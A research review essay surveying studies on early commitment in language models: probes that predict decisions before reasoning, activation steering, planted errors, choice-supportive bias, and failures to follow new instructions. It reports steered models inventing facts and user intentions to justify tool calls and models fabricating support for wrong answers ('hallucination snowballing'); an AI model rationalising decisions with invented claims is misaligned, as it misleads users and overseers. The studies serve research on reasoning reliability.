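The strongest claims about early commitment concern decisions that a probe can predict before the model has written any reasoning. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to predict whether a model would call an external tool or reply without one. The probes used activations from Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, taken just before the first reasoning token, and were tested on two benchmarks. Success was measured by AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random case with a tool call above a random case without one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC was above 0.9 in all four combinations of model and benchmark and above 0.95 in three.

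The linear probe performed worse about 5% of the way into the reasoning but recovered by the end. The decision it read at the start matched the one it read at the end more than 80% of the time. The dip might mean that the model briefly reconsidered its decision, or only that the information moved to a form that a linear probe reads less well.

Esakkiraja and colleagues then steered the models along the difference between the average activations for the two decisions. They summarize the effect as changing the decision in 7% to 79% of cases, though the rate was as low as 3% at some weaker settings. At the strongest settings, it ranged from 11%, when they pushed GLM away from using a tool on one benchmark, to 79%, when they pushed it towards using one on the other. Steering along a direction from an unrelated true-or-false task changed no decisions, so the effect was specific to the decision.

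The steered reasoning often justified the new decision. When a user asked to hear the song "Baby Shark" and the only tool available set the volume, Qwen3-4B normally explained that it couldn't play music. Under steering, it instead produced reasoning that led to setting the volume to 100. Two judge models classified traces from one set of cases where steering had made Qwen3-4B call a tool. They agreed on 58 traces, and found invented facts, parameter values or user intentions in 53 of those.

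These results show that the direction can influence the decision, but they don't show that the state before the first token had already determined it. The researchers steered throughout the prompt and the whole reply, as McKenzie and colleagues did with irrelevant latents, so the steering also acted on every later step of reasoning. The flip rates also don't measure resistance to evidence. A low rate may mean that the model's decision is hard to change, or that the list of tools in the prompt continues to indicate the right one.

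### What an early probe may be reading

A probe can predict whether a model's answer will be correct before the model has settled on one. In *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, David (2025) trained a probe on Qwen3-8B's activations after four reasoning tokens. It predicted whether the model's answer to a mathematics problem would be correct with an AUC of 0.84. But half the problems were easy and half were hard, and the model solved 85.1% of the easy ones and 32.1% of the hard ones. Guessing "correct" for every easy problem and "wrong" for every hard one would give an AUC of about 0.77.

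David controlled for this by testing each group separately, which lowered the AUC to 0.77 for the easy problems and 0.72 for the hard ones. The remaining signal may partly reflect difficulty, which also varies within each group. Even perfect predictions of success would not show that the model had already settled on an answer, since a teacher may know that a student will get a long division right before the student knows the quotient.

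The tool-use probes raise a similar worry. The prompt already contains the request and the list of tools, so a probe could detect whether any tool fits the request, which the model may consider only later when it decides. *Why2Speak* (2026) compared a probe with a classifier that saw only the text, using a model that could either act or abstain. The text-only classifier reached an AUC of 0.631. The probe stayed between 0.64 and 0.68 through three quarters of the reasoning and rose to 0.976 only at the end. In that setting, the early probe scored well above chance but added almost nothing to what could be predicted from the prompt.

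During reasoning, the probe may also pick up the word the model is about to write. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested this on artificial puzzles with several candidate answers. They looked at the token just before Qwen3.5-4B first mentioned a wrong candidate. The traces all ended with the correct answer but hadn't yet named it at that point. A probe trained to predict the next candidate was right 96.6% of the time. One trained to predict the final answer was right 22.1% of the time, against 18.6% by chance.

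Han and colleagues also replaced the activation at that point with one from just before the mention of another candidate. The model then named the other candidate next in 70% of cases, but its final answer almost never changed.

On multiple-choice exam questions, the result was the opposite. For Qwen3-8B, the probe beat its baseline by 63 percentage points when predicting the final answer and by 23 when predicting the next option mentioned. Before any option letter had appeared, it already beat the baseline by 40 points for the final answer. On questions the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's answer 80% of the time and the correct one 12%, so it wasn't just detecting the correct answer. The two experiments used different models, tasks and types of probe, and an attempt to separate the effects of these differences failed because some probes didn't train properly. Still, the exam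 results are good evidence that some models represent their answer well before they write it.

A model's activations can also contain information that doesn't control the output in any simple way. Dalton (2026, *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*) could reliably read the carries in multi-digit addition by probing Olmo-3-7B. But transplanting activations from a problem with the opposite carry never produced the predicted answer in 64 test pairs. The intervention may have missed the right location, so this doesn't prove that the carries don't affect the answer.

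### Early answers and contrary reasoning

Finding out whether an early answer resists change requires giving the model a reason to change it. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, did both halves of the experiment. They probed five Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, just before the reasoning began on four kinds of yes-or-no question. Then they took 50 correct answers per model and task and altered the reasoning. In one condition they replaced it with an ellipsis. In the other, GPT-5 made small edits so that the model's own reasoning implied the opposite answer without stating it. The ranges cover the five models:

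| Task | AUC before reasoning | Answer changed without reasoning | Answer changed with wrong reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.99–1.00 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Judging social behaviour | 0.99–1.00 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Judging claims about sport | 0.81–0.96 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical deduction | 0.69–0.88 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

In the first two rows, anachronisms and social behaviour, the probe could predict the answer almost perfectly before the reasoning began, and the models could usually reach that answer without writing any reasoning. Yet wrong reasoning changed most answers about anachronisms and far fewer about social behaviour. On logical deduction, where the early signal was weakest, answers changed less often than on anachronisms. A probe's accuracy before the reasoning is therefore a poor guide to how easily wrong reasoning will change the answer.

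Cox and colleagues describe these answers as formed early but "held defeasibly", which seems right for anachronisms. The flip rates may overstate how easily the models change their answers, because the altered reasoning led straight to the final answer, leaving no room to correct the mistake. The models are also small and weren't trained for long reasoning. In gpt-oss-20b, which was trained for it, the early signal was weaker on every task except anachronisms, and even on anachronisms, steering along that signal had almost no effect on the answer.

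Cox and colleagues started from correct answers, so a model that kept its answer despite the wrong reasoning was behaving well. Most stable answers on easy benchmarks may likewise persist because they are correct. Evidence of harmful persistence would be a wrong answer that forms early and remains despite reasoning that should correct it.

*Committed Before Reasoning* tested Qwen3-8B on whether a user who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 100 meters away. The car has to come along, but even with a budget of 4,096 thinking tokens, the model recommended walking in 85–100% of samples, depending on the system prompt. In one trace, it considered that the car might already be parked near the car wash, then moved on without working out how the car would get there.

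Nine of the ten correct answers came from samples with thinking switched on, so reasoning did occasionally help the model answer correctly. The study also used a second model, trained to answer questions about activations, to read the first model's state in six of the correct samples just before the answer. The second model read five of the six as "walk". If that reading is accurate, the first model overcame an early leaning toward "walk" only at the last moment, but six samples are too few to establish this.

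## Does a model's own earlier text hold it to a wrong course?

Language models sometimes defend a wrong answer with claims that they reject when asked about them separately. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, found this in ChatGPT and GPT-4. They wrote 1,500 yes-or-no questions that are hard to answer without working through steps: whether a number is prime, whether a US senator from a given state attended a given college, and whether a list of flights connects two cities. Both models nearly always began with yes or no and explained afterwards. ChatGPT was right on 40% of the questions and GPT-4 on 17%.

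When asked whether 9677 is prime, GPT-4 wrote that it isn't, because 13 × 745 = 9677. In a fresh conversation, it recognised that 13 is not a factor of 9677. In such checks, GPT-4 rejected 87% of its own false claims, and ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own. Zhang and colleagues call this pattern "hallucination snowballing", where a hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact.

The first word was little better than a guess, because these questions need more sequential steps than a transformer can perform before it writes anything. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models then invented support for the guess because training had taught them to continue a text consistently. When the models reasoned before answering, they got none of the questions about senators wrong, at most 10% of those about primes and at most 30% of those about flights. These results fit the explanation,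 but the comparison with a fresh conversation could be misleading. The correct answer to the checking questions was no, so a general tendency to say no would raise the models' scores. Each checking question also focuses on a single fact, which might help even if the earlier answer were still in the conversation.

*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) looked for snowballing in longer texts by Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. An unsupported claim was more likely after another unsupported claim than after a supported one, by a factor that rose with model size from 1.28 to 2.85. Part of this difference came from topics the models knew little about. In replies that contained both kinds of claim, the factor ranged from 1.08 to 1.71. Even in these replies, errors could cluster because a passage turns to obscure details. The factor could also rise with size because larger models make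 fewer errors after a supported claim. Researchers have to plant the earlier text themselves to find out whether it causes later errors.

### Planting a wrong start

In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) inserted four kinds of text at the start of a model's reasoning: empty rambling, reasoning about an unrelated question, a solution to a slightly altered version of the question, and reasoning about the right question that led to a wrong answer. They mainly tested versions of DeepSeek-R1 with 7 to 70 billion parameters on mathematics, science and coding problems.

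Without planted text, the models' accuracy averaged above 70%. All four kinds of planted text lowered it, in the worst case by 92% of a model's original score. Yet when Yang and colleagues asked the models to judge the planted texts, most recognized that the rambling and the unrelated reasoning were unhelpful. They were much worse at spotting the wrong solutions, which takes more work.

Pieces of unrelated reasoning, cut to 10% of their full length, hurt the largest model more than the smallest. The smallest model's accuracy was 1.3 times the largest's. Two other model families showed similar results. Yang and colleagues read 30 of the 70-billion-parameter model's failures and found that it had carried on with the unrelated problem in 28 of them. It had stopped to reconsider in 29, but only to check steps within that problem.

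The results for full-length texts are harder to interpret. These texts ran to the end of a solution and often included a final answer, so the natural continuation was to stop reasoning and report that answer. They test whether a model reconsiders a finished solution more than whether it changes course partway. Adding "But wait, let me think again" raised accuracy by 15 to 34 percentage points for the wrong solutions and the full solutions to altered questions, but accuracy reached at most about half its normal level. An instruction in the prompt to look for mistakes had almost no effect.

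Yang and colleagues planted text from other traces, which a model may treat differently from its own. *Learning from Peers in Reasoning Models* (2025) used each model's own failed attempts at ten problems from the 2024 AIME competition that the model sometimes solved. For each problem, the model wrote 16 continuations from the first 15% of a wrong attempt. Accuracy was nearly 20 percentage points lower than when the model started from scratch, an effect the paper calls the "Prefix Dominance Trap".

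The estimate is rough because it uses only ten problems per model. A beginning this short may also contain only an unpromising method, with no answer or mistake, so the drop is better evidence that models persist in an approach than that they persist in a conclusion. The models could use a better approach when given one. When parallel attempts at the same problem included short summaries of one another along the way, the drop for a 14-billion-parameter model shrank from 19.9 to 7.8 points.

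### One bad step in good reasoning

Reasoning models recover much better when the bad text interrupts their own correct work. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) let nine models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters solve problems, then altered each reasoning trace at points between 10% and 90% of the way through. Some alterations added a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact or the start of reasoning about something else. The model continued from each altered point eight times and passed if at least five continuations reached the right answer.

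Most models passed the test on nearly every problem. The two strongest stayed above 99% accuracy even when von Recum and colleagues added five wrong steps and let the models reason after each one.

Several of the same DeepSeek models appear in both studies, so the contrast with Yang and colleagues probably comes from how the studies were designed. Von Recum and colleagues used only problems that all the models had solved, and they left the model's correct reasoning in place before the wrong step. A model that began with planted text had no earlier reasoning to return to, only the question. If a model weighs the context as evidence, one wrong step after pages of correct reasoning should have little effect.

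Earlier alterations also did more damage, as this account predicts. On logic problems, adding the word "Wait" after an unrelated passage raised the pass rate by about 20 percentage points when the passage came 10% of the way through, and by 7 when it came near the end. In both studies, models therefore had difficulty moving on from an unrelated opening.

Expressions of doubt seem to help models recover. In ordinary traces, about 15% of sentences questioned the reasoning before them. This share jumped after the reasoning was altered and returned to normal within about five sentences. Von Recum and colleagues also had another model paraphrase the reasoning without changing its content, which removed much of the doubt. The reasoning models then continued in the more confident style, expressing doubt in only 7.6% of sentences, which made them less likely to catch mistakes. Their accuracy fell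 more consistently than after any other alteration.

A model can also carry a wrong result to the end of its reasoning and still give the correct answer. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, planted single errors such as 3 + 4 = 6. In one case, the error led a DeepSeek model to conclude its reasoning with $20, but it then gave the correct answer of $18. On grade-school problems, the three DeepSeek models reached a wrong result in their reasoning but then answered correctly in 55–78% of cases, and they openly corrected the error in fewer than 6%. Qwen3-4B openly corrected it in 43% of cases on the same problems and 82% on harder ones.

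Phan and colleagues infer that the models detect errors without mentioning them. A simpler explanation is that the problems are easy enough for the models to solve again while writing the final reply. The pattern remained when the researchers hid the question, which is evidence against this explanation. But reasoning often restates the numbers in the question, so the models may still have been able to solve the problems again.

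Smaller models without this kind of training are more vulnerable to errors. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) planted errors in the reasoning of 13 models. Mathematical errors reduced the small models' accuracy by 50–60% and the large models' accuracy by much less. Unnecessary steps reduced accuracy by at most 6%, even in the smallest models.

But how often models recover from planted mistakes is a poor guide to how often they recover from their own. When Phan and colleagues planted nothing, models whose reasoning ended on a wrong result went on to give the right answer in at most about one case in nine. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (Theron, 2026) examined 2,017 solutions in which one of four models had made a mistake on a mathematics problem it sometimes solved. Only 231 (11%) still reached the right answer. This isn't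 surprising, since few models would write 3 + 4 = 6 unprompted. A model gave its own mistakes enough probability to write them, and it may give them just as much when it checks its work.

### Showing or hiding the first answer

Researchers can measure how a model's answer affects its later judgement by comparing cases in which the model sees the answer with cases in which it doesn't. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) did this with Gemma 3 12B in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*. They asked it 2,000 two-option questions about the latitudes of cities, such as whether Ban Pa Sak lies at 16.8 or 25.3 degrees.

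After the model answered, the researchers repeated the question in a second prompt and asked for a final answer. This prompt either showed the model's first answer or replaced it with "xx". It also described another language model with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%, whose answer was the same as the first answer, the opposite, or blanked out. This adviser didn't exist, which let the researchers choose its answers. They tested every question under all 36 combinations of these conditions.

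A language model has only its context, so replacing its answer with "xx" removes the decision completely, whereas a person who reconsiders a decision remembers having made it. The question and the model's knowledge stay the same, and the researchers still know what the model chose and what probability it gave that choice. Comparing runs with the answer visible and hidden therefore isolates the effect of a few tokens. In this experiment, those tokens shouldn't affect an ideal reasoner, because the model answered without written working and its answer contained nothing that it couldn't compute again from the question.

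Overall, Gemma changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when it could see its first answer and in 32.5% when it couldn't. The table separates these figures by type of advice. The confidence columns give the average gap between the model's final confidence in its first answer and that of an ideal Bayesian observer. Positive numbers mean overconfidence. The overall average implies the 12% figure.

| Advice | Changed, answer hidden | Changed, answer shown | Confidence gap, hidden | Confidence gap, shown |
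|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | about 12% | 0% | +0.001 | +0.210 |
| Same as first answer | near 0% | 0% | +0.051 | +0.090 |
| Opposite | 85.0% | 39.2% | −0.300 | +0.086 |

The first row shows the effect of seeing the answer most clearly, because nothing else in the prompt bears on which option is right. The model's confidence was almost exactly what it should have been when its answer was hidden, but 0.21 too high when the answer was visible, and then it never changed its mind. Kumaran and colleagues call this a choice-supportive bias, after people's tendency to think better of an option once they have chosen it.

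The model might have just copied its earlier answer. To test this, the researchers asked which of two numbers was even, a task the model always got right, and sometimes presented the wrong answer as the model's own. It changed the wrong answer in 74.5% of cases and the right one in only 8.8%, so it was still taking the question into account. But it kept an obviously wrong answer about a quarter of the time, averaged over the types of advice.

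Another possibility is that models rely more on what is in the context than on what they learned in training. Kumaran and colleagues invented cities and listed their latitudes in the prompt, so both the facts and the first answer were in the context. The effect was about the same: models changed their answer in 17.2% of cases when the first answer was visible and 33.2% when it was hidden.

### Stubborn and easily shaken

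The last row of the table shows a second bias, which works against the first. Let $p$ be the model's confidence in its first answer and $q$ the adviser's stated accuracy. If the adviser disagrees, an ideal observer's confidence in the first answer becomes

$$p' = \frac{p(1-q)}{p(1-q) + (1-p)q}$$

With $p = 0.8$ and $q = 0.7$, confidence should fall to 0.63, and the observer should keep the answer. When Gemma couldn't see its first answer, opposing advice changed its confidence 2.58 times as much as it should have. In this example, a drop that much larger would take confidence from 0.8 to 0.37, and the model would switch. Supporting advice had close to the right effect, with a ratio of 1.10.

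An ideal observer switches to an adviser's answer only if the adviser is more likely to be right. Gemma switched at much higher confidence than an ideal observer would. With its own answer hidden, it usually switched when its confidence was below 0.96 if the adviser was 70% accurate, below 0.92 if the adviser was 60% accurate, and below 0.77 if the adviser was 50% accurate, which is no better than chance on a question with two options.

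Part of the asymmetry between opposing and supporting advice arises because a confidence of 0.8 can fall much further than it can rise. In the example above, advice that moved the log-odds 2.5 times too far in either direction would give ratios of about 2.8 for opposing advice and 1.7 for supporting advice. The measured ratio for supporting advice was well below 1.7, so the limited room to rise probably doesn't explain all of the asymmetry.

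These two biases explain how the same model can keep an answer too readily in some cases and abandon it too readily in others. A model becomes more confident when it can see its own answer, but contradiction lowers its confidence too far. In the example, opposing advice reduces confidence to 0.37 when the answer is hidden. When the answer was visible, Gemma overreacted by a factor of 2.0 on average, and seeing the answer added about 0.21 to its confidence. Applying these averages to the example gives a confidence of about 0.67, so the model would keep its answer. Which bias has the larger effect depends on how confident the model was, how reliable the adviser seems and whether the first answer is still in the context.

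When Gemma saw both its own answer and opposing advice, its average confidence came fairly close to the ideal because its unwarranted confidence in that answer and its overreaction to criticism largely cancelled out. Hiding a model's earlier answers therefore might not improve its judgement, since that would remove only the first error.

GPT-4o and o1-preview, a reasoning model, also changed their answers less often when they could see their original answers, so the bias is not limited to models that answer without reasoning. Kumaran and colleagues have since published the work in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, reporting both biases across a range of models and in reasoning tasks as well as factual questions. The experiment covers a single challenge, so it can't show how a model yields to a user who keeps insisting.

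Theron found a similar combination within a single solution. The four models stated their confidence after each step, and it still averaged between 95.1% and 99.9% at their first mistake. Theron then replaced the confidence stated at that step with either 10% or 95% and let the model continue. The lower number raised the share of solutions that recovered by 3.7 to 22.5 percentage points, depending on the model. When placed after a correct step, it reduced the share of right answers by up to 22.8 points. So the models could often repair a mistake once the text cast doubt on it, but doubt also led them to abandon correct work. The doubt appeared in the model's own text, which suggests that earlier text can lead a model to change course as well as hold it to one.

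### The same mistake from someone else

A visible answer could boost the model's confidence because of its content or because the model wrote it. Kumaran and colleagues repeated the latitude experiment but told Gemma that the first answer had come from another language model of similar size. Gemma now changed the answer in 33.2% of cases when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden, which is not a meaningful difference. In this experiment, authorship was therefore necessary for the bias. *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators* (Zhuang, 2025) similarly found a stronger bias when AI agents perceived that they controlled the choice.

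Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested whether models correct a mistake more readily when it comes from the user. In one example, a model's reply to "What is the answer of 1 + 1?" already contains "The answer is 3", and the model ends its turn without correcting it. When the user's message contains the same sentence, the model explains that the answer is 2. Tsui measures the difference as

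$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{error in the model's turn})}{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{error in the user's turn})}$$

A model that recovered from 80% of errors in the user's turn and 28% of the same errors in its own would have a blind spot of 65%. The average over 14 models without reasoning training was 64.5%. Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model from 2025, had a blind spot of 41.4%.

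However, moving the error between the user's turn and the model's changes more than who appears to have made it. A user who states a sum and an answer seems to be asking for a response, whereas a model's reply that already contains an answer needs little added. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate these differences, and claims only that the conversational role matters. Adding "Wait" after the error in the model's own turn makes the model less likely to stop, without changing who made the error. In Tsui's tests, this shrank the blind spot by 89.3% on average, and Qwen3-32B with its reasoning mode switched off went from 4.5% correct to 79.3%.

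Some evidence suggests that the role itself also matters. To find a direction for conversational role, Tsui took a model's activations when the error was in its own turn, subtracted those when the error was in the user's turn, and averaged the differences. Steering two models along this direction, away from their own role and only at the last token of the error, made them correct more of their own errors. Adding "Wait" barely moved the activations along this direction, so "Wait" must work in another way.

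For natural mistakes, it matters much less whether the mistake is attributed to the model or the user. Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's. The models caught only 4.3–10.8% of them. The large blind spot therefore applies to planted errors that the models can detect. With their own errors, the greater problem seems to be that the models don't detect them, whoever appears to have made them. Some of these errors may reflect gaps in the models' knowledge.

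Authorship also seems to matter less in reasoning models, whose blind spot was small and sometimes negative. When von Recum and colleagues had models continue each other's altered traces, recovery depended far more on which model continued the trace than on which model began it. QwQ-32B passed on 99.3% of problems when it continued its own traces and 97.1% when it continued those of a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters. The DeepSeek model passed on 65.3% with its own traces and 67.1% with QwQ's.

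Training probably explains much of the difference between the two kinds of model. Tsui counted words such as "Wait" and "However" in training data and found that most examples in ordinary instruction sets contained none, while the typical example contained 30 in one large collection of reasoning traces and 170 in another. A model trained mostly on finished, error-free answers has had little chance to learn that a reply can change course. When Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 reasoning traces, its blind spot shrank by 76%, even though almost none of the traces were about mathematics and most of the test problems were. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) trained models to continue from the beginnings of failed attempts, which made them better at recovering from early mistakes.

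## Can a new instruction redirect a model already under way?

When a user changes a request partway through, the new instruction competes with the earlier context. *Overcoming State Inertia* uses the term "state inertia" for a model's failure to update when the latest message conflicts with the conversation's history. For example, if a user said ten turns ago that they love spicy food but now mentions a stomach ache, the model should prioritize the newer fact.

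The study tested this by establishing a pattern over about 20,000 tokens and then telling the model to break it. There were 20 dialogues for each of seven kinds of change. The table gives the share in which Phi-3.5-mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, followed the new instruction, before and after the study's remedy:

| Pattern in the history | New instruction | Original model | With remedy |
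|---|---|---|---|
| Logs in JSON | Use a Markdown table | 25% | 55% |
| 500-word essays | Answer in one word | 45% | 55% |
| Shakespearean English | Use modern slang | 100% | 95% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | Give only the answer | 100% | 100% |
| Countries matched to capitals | Match countries to currencies | 95% | 95% |
| Code in which A means Apple | A now means Ant | 95% | 100% |
| Ordinary prose | Avoid the letter "e" | 5% | 20% |

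In four of the seven rows, a single instruction almost always overcame thousands of tokens of contrary history. Most failures involved format, length or spelling. In one, the model answered a request for a Markdown table with a JSON object containing the words "Markdown" and "Table".

### Context or training?

These percentages don't show how often the model would have failed without the history. Avoiding the letter "e" is hard for a small model in any context, so the 5% in the last row may have little to do with the ordinary prose that came before. Sticking to a pattern counts as persistence of an activated concept only if the current context activated the pattern. Training may instead have made the pattern likely in almost any context.

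To separate them, an experimenter can give the same instruction after a history that conflicts with it and after a neutral history of the same length. If $f$ is the rate at which the model fails to follow the instruction, the effect of the conflicting pattern is

$$f_{\text{conflict}} - f_{\text{neutral}}$$

The neutral history controls for context length, since a long context can make a model less reliable whatever it contains. A third condition with no history measures how often the model fails from habit or lack of ability. If a model used the letter "e" in 95% of replies after the conflicting history and in 92% after the neutral one, the conflicting pattern would account for only three percentage points of the failure rate.

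Another test in the same study better separates the effect of the context from that of training. A 16,000-token text assigned a variable one value, such as 3214, about 100 times, and then assigned it a new value once near the end. When asked for the final value, Phi-3.5-mini failed in 73 of 100 cases. Training can't have taught it to prefer an arbitrary number, so its preference for the old value must have come from the text. The model also weighed the evidence incorrectly, since a single reassignment should override any number of earlier assignments.

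The study's programming dialogues are harder to interpret. In each of these 200 dialogues, the user set a constraint, had the model build on it for several turns and then reversed the constraint. The model kept the old approach in 41.5% of them. The rate was 76% when the user wanted object-oriented code rewritten in a functional style and 12% when the user wanted a security flaw fixed. Rewriting the whole design takes more work than fixing a flaw, which probably explains part of this difference. Training may also favour secure code, which would have made the security instruction easier to follow.

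### Making older text count for less

The proposed explanation for state inertia is that a short new instruction gets a smaller share of the attention weights as the history grows. The remedy lowers the attention score of text from $d$ turns ago by $\lambda d/\tau$, with $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\tau = 8$. Before the weights are rescaled to sum to one, this multiplies each of them by

$$e^{-\lambda d/\tau} = e^{-d/16}$$

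Text from eight turns ago keeps about 61% of its original weight, so the penalty is fairly mild. The system prompt, which holds the standing instructions, is exempt. The remedy also trains the model on pairs of replies, one that fits the current state of the conversation and one that fits an earlier state. Recent turns have more influence on this training.

A judge model compared the resulting replies with the original model's in long everyday conversations. The replies won 47.7% of comparisons with the attention penalty alone, 48.0% with the training alone, and 54.9% with both. Telling the original model in its prompt to prioritise the latest instruction was less effective, with its replies winning 44.1%.

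With both parts in place, failures on the repeated-value test fell from 73% to 22%. In the programming dialogues, the average rate of keeping the old approach fell only from 41.5% to 37.4%. The rate fell most, from 40% to 15%, when the user wanted tests to stop contacting real databases and services, but it rose from 12% to 33% on security fixes. A penalty based on distance weakens all old text, including constraints that still apply. A second version strengthens the penalty when the new message resembles an earlier one. This can identify a contradiction, but it can also misclassify a refinement as one.

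### Changing the task while a model is reasoning

In those dialogues, the new instruction came between turns. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, instead changed the task while models were still reasoning. They gave open models mathematics and programming problems with a changed or missing detail, then inserted a correction between 10% and 90% of the way through the reasoning trace. One programming problem initially gave the range of a jury's scores as 0 to y, and the correction changed it to 1 to y. The model needed the correction to get the right answer.

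Accuracy fell by up to 60% when the correction came late. Wu and colleagues attribute about 80% of the errors to what they call "self-doubt", in which the model treats the correction as doubtful and continues with its original reasoning. In the jury problem, one model repeated the correction, compared it with the different range in the original statement, and alternated between the two.

The models had some reason to doubt the correction, because it appeared inside their own reasoning, where users don't normally write, although the system prompt had warned them to expect updates. When Wu and colleagues added a short note in the model's voice confirming that the update came from the user, the problem disappeared on two easier sets of mathematics questions. It shrank but remained on competition mathematics and programming. Putting the correction in a separate user message also worked better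 than inserting it without the note. At least on the easier questions, then, the models had failed to change course because they didn't trust the correction.

With the note, gpt-oss-20b's accuracy on programming problems no longer depended on how late the correction came. In other cases, later corrections still reduced accuracy more. Part of the remaining loss may come from having to reconcile two versions of a problem. An experimenter could test this by putting the altered problem and the correction together in the prompt before the model starts to reason. If accuracy were just as low, the reasoning already in the trace would not be the cause.

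An instruction can also redirect a model too strongly. When Wu and colleagues told models to answer faster, some stopped reasoning almost immediately, and accuracy on the harder problems fell by up to 30%. Forcing the reasoning to end led some models to continue it in the answer, which could become ten times as long as usual. In programming tasks, they wrote their reasoning in code comments.

### Answering the earlier question

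A model may act on a new request but still answer the old one. Thakur, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *SteerSearch*, found this in models that search for information over several steps. In one example, a user asks which team Louis Dunbar played for, and the model identifies the Harlem Globetrotters. The user then interrupts to ask how many countries the team has played in. The model may look up the number of countries but still reply with the team's name. Thakur and colleagues call this "answer-target anchoring", which is unrelated to the anchoring effect in which an irrelevant number skews an estimate.

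One study took questions that require several searches and split each one into a series of requests that arrived during the search. A Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, trained to search for the answer to one fixed question, averaged 33.9% on the original questions and 11.1% on the split versions. A newer 4-billion-parameter model with the same training fell much less, from 41.5% to 36.6%. Some of these errors may not involve the earlier question, because a follow-up about "that team" also requires the model to work out which team the user means.

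Training on interrupted searches raised accuracy on the split questions to 31.3% for the first model and 44.6% for the second, without lowering average accuracy on ordinary questions. During this training, Thakur and colleagues deleted any answer the model gave before the last request, so that it wouldn't influence what followed. The improvement suggests models answer the earlier question partly because they've had little practice at changing goals. But training on fixed questions can't be the whole cause, since both models lost about half their accuracy on the split versions before any search training.

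In this case, training may give the model a tendency to answer the question it started with, but the context determines which question that is. Comparing the model's responses to the final request with and without the earlier search would show the combined effect of training and context. Comparing models with different training, as Thakur and colleagues did, shows how much of that effect training can remove.

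### Forgetting too much

Voice assistants face the same problem when a user interrupts them. Modi, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *EchoChain*, tested four commercial voice models on 200 conversations in which the user added or changed a requirement while the model was speaking. The best model handled 48.5% of the conversations correctly and the worst 16.5%. Human reviewers sorted the failures into three main types:

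| Type of failure | Example | Failures across the four models |
|---|---|---|
| The new information doesn't change the reply properly | Acknowledges that the user avoids caffeine, then recommends a drink with caffeine | 182 |
| An earlier requirement is lost | Stops giving times in both time zones after a second interruption | 202 |
| The original task is abandoned | Answers only the interruption and never finishes the comparison the user wanted | 131 |

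Only the first type, which Modi and colleagues call "contextual inertia", is resistance to changing direction. It accounts for about 35% of the 527 failures. In most of the others, the model dropped something it should have kept. Simply giving the latest message more weight could therefore make these models worse.

The mix of failures also varied between models. Contextual inertia made up half of Amazon Nova Sonic 2's failures but less than a quarter of Gemini Live's. Gemini Live more often dropped a requirement or abandoned the task. A single score for how well a model handles interruptions would hide these opposite problems.

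Modi and colleagues also ran 48 of the conversations with the same new information arriving after the model had finished speaking. Failures across the four models fell 40%, from 92 to 55. This is a useful control because only the timing changes. However, the benchmark includes only conversations in which an automatic classifier detected a failure in the interrupted version. If the 48 came from the benchmark, some failures would probably have disappeared in a second run even with the interruption, so the 40% may overstate the effect of timing. Both versions also include the earlier conversation, so the comparison can't separate its influence from the model's usual behavior.

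### Reasoning when told not to

Some studies use "inertia" for behaviour that needs no earlier pattern in the context. Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Inertia*, gave six models questions with their thinking mode switched off or, for Gemini 3 Flash, set to its minimum. In a stricter condition, they also told the models to give the final answer "directly without any reasoning". A judge model checked whether each reply contained a visible step of inference. Its decisions matched those of human annotators on 98.8% of a sample of 600 replies.

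| Type of answer | Visible reasoning with thinking mode off | Visible reasoning with the added instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 5.15% | 0.12% |
| Multiple choice | 45.57% | 5.39% |
| Open-ended | 99.69% | 62.00% |

The instruction nearly eliminated visible reasoning when the model only had to choose an answer, but most replies to open-ended questions, which were all mathematics problems, still contained some. Accuracy on the open-ended questions fell by about 15 percentage points on average in the five models whose thinking mode could be switched off completely.

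This drop suggests that the models were reasoning in writing because they needed the extra sequential steps. Lei and colleagues found an even larger drop when they used a prefill that began "The answer is" and opened the box for the final answer. Average accuracy on open-ended questions across four models fell from 83.8% to 32.8%. It is misleading to call written reasoning "inertia" when the model needs it to answer correctly.

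The type of answer requested can affect how often a model shows its reasoning, even when the underlying problem is the same. Lei and colleagues rewrote multiple-choice questions with numerical answers for Qwen3-32B, again with thinking mode off. The model showed its reasoning in 87.0% of replies to the original questions, in 90.1% when it had to produce the number itself, and in 36.9% when it had to say whether a proposed number was correct. Its accuracy was about the same on the multiple-choice and yes-or-no versions (77.8% and 78.9%). But guessing is right half the time on a balanced set of yes-or-no questions and less often on multiple choice, so similar accuracy doesn't mean that the model solved the problems equally well without writing out the steps.

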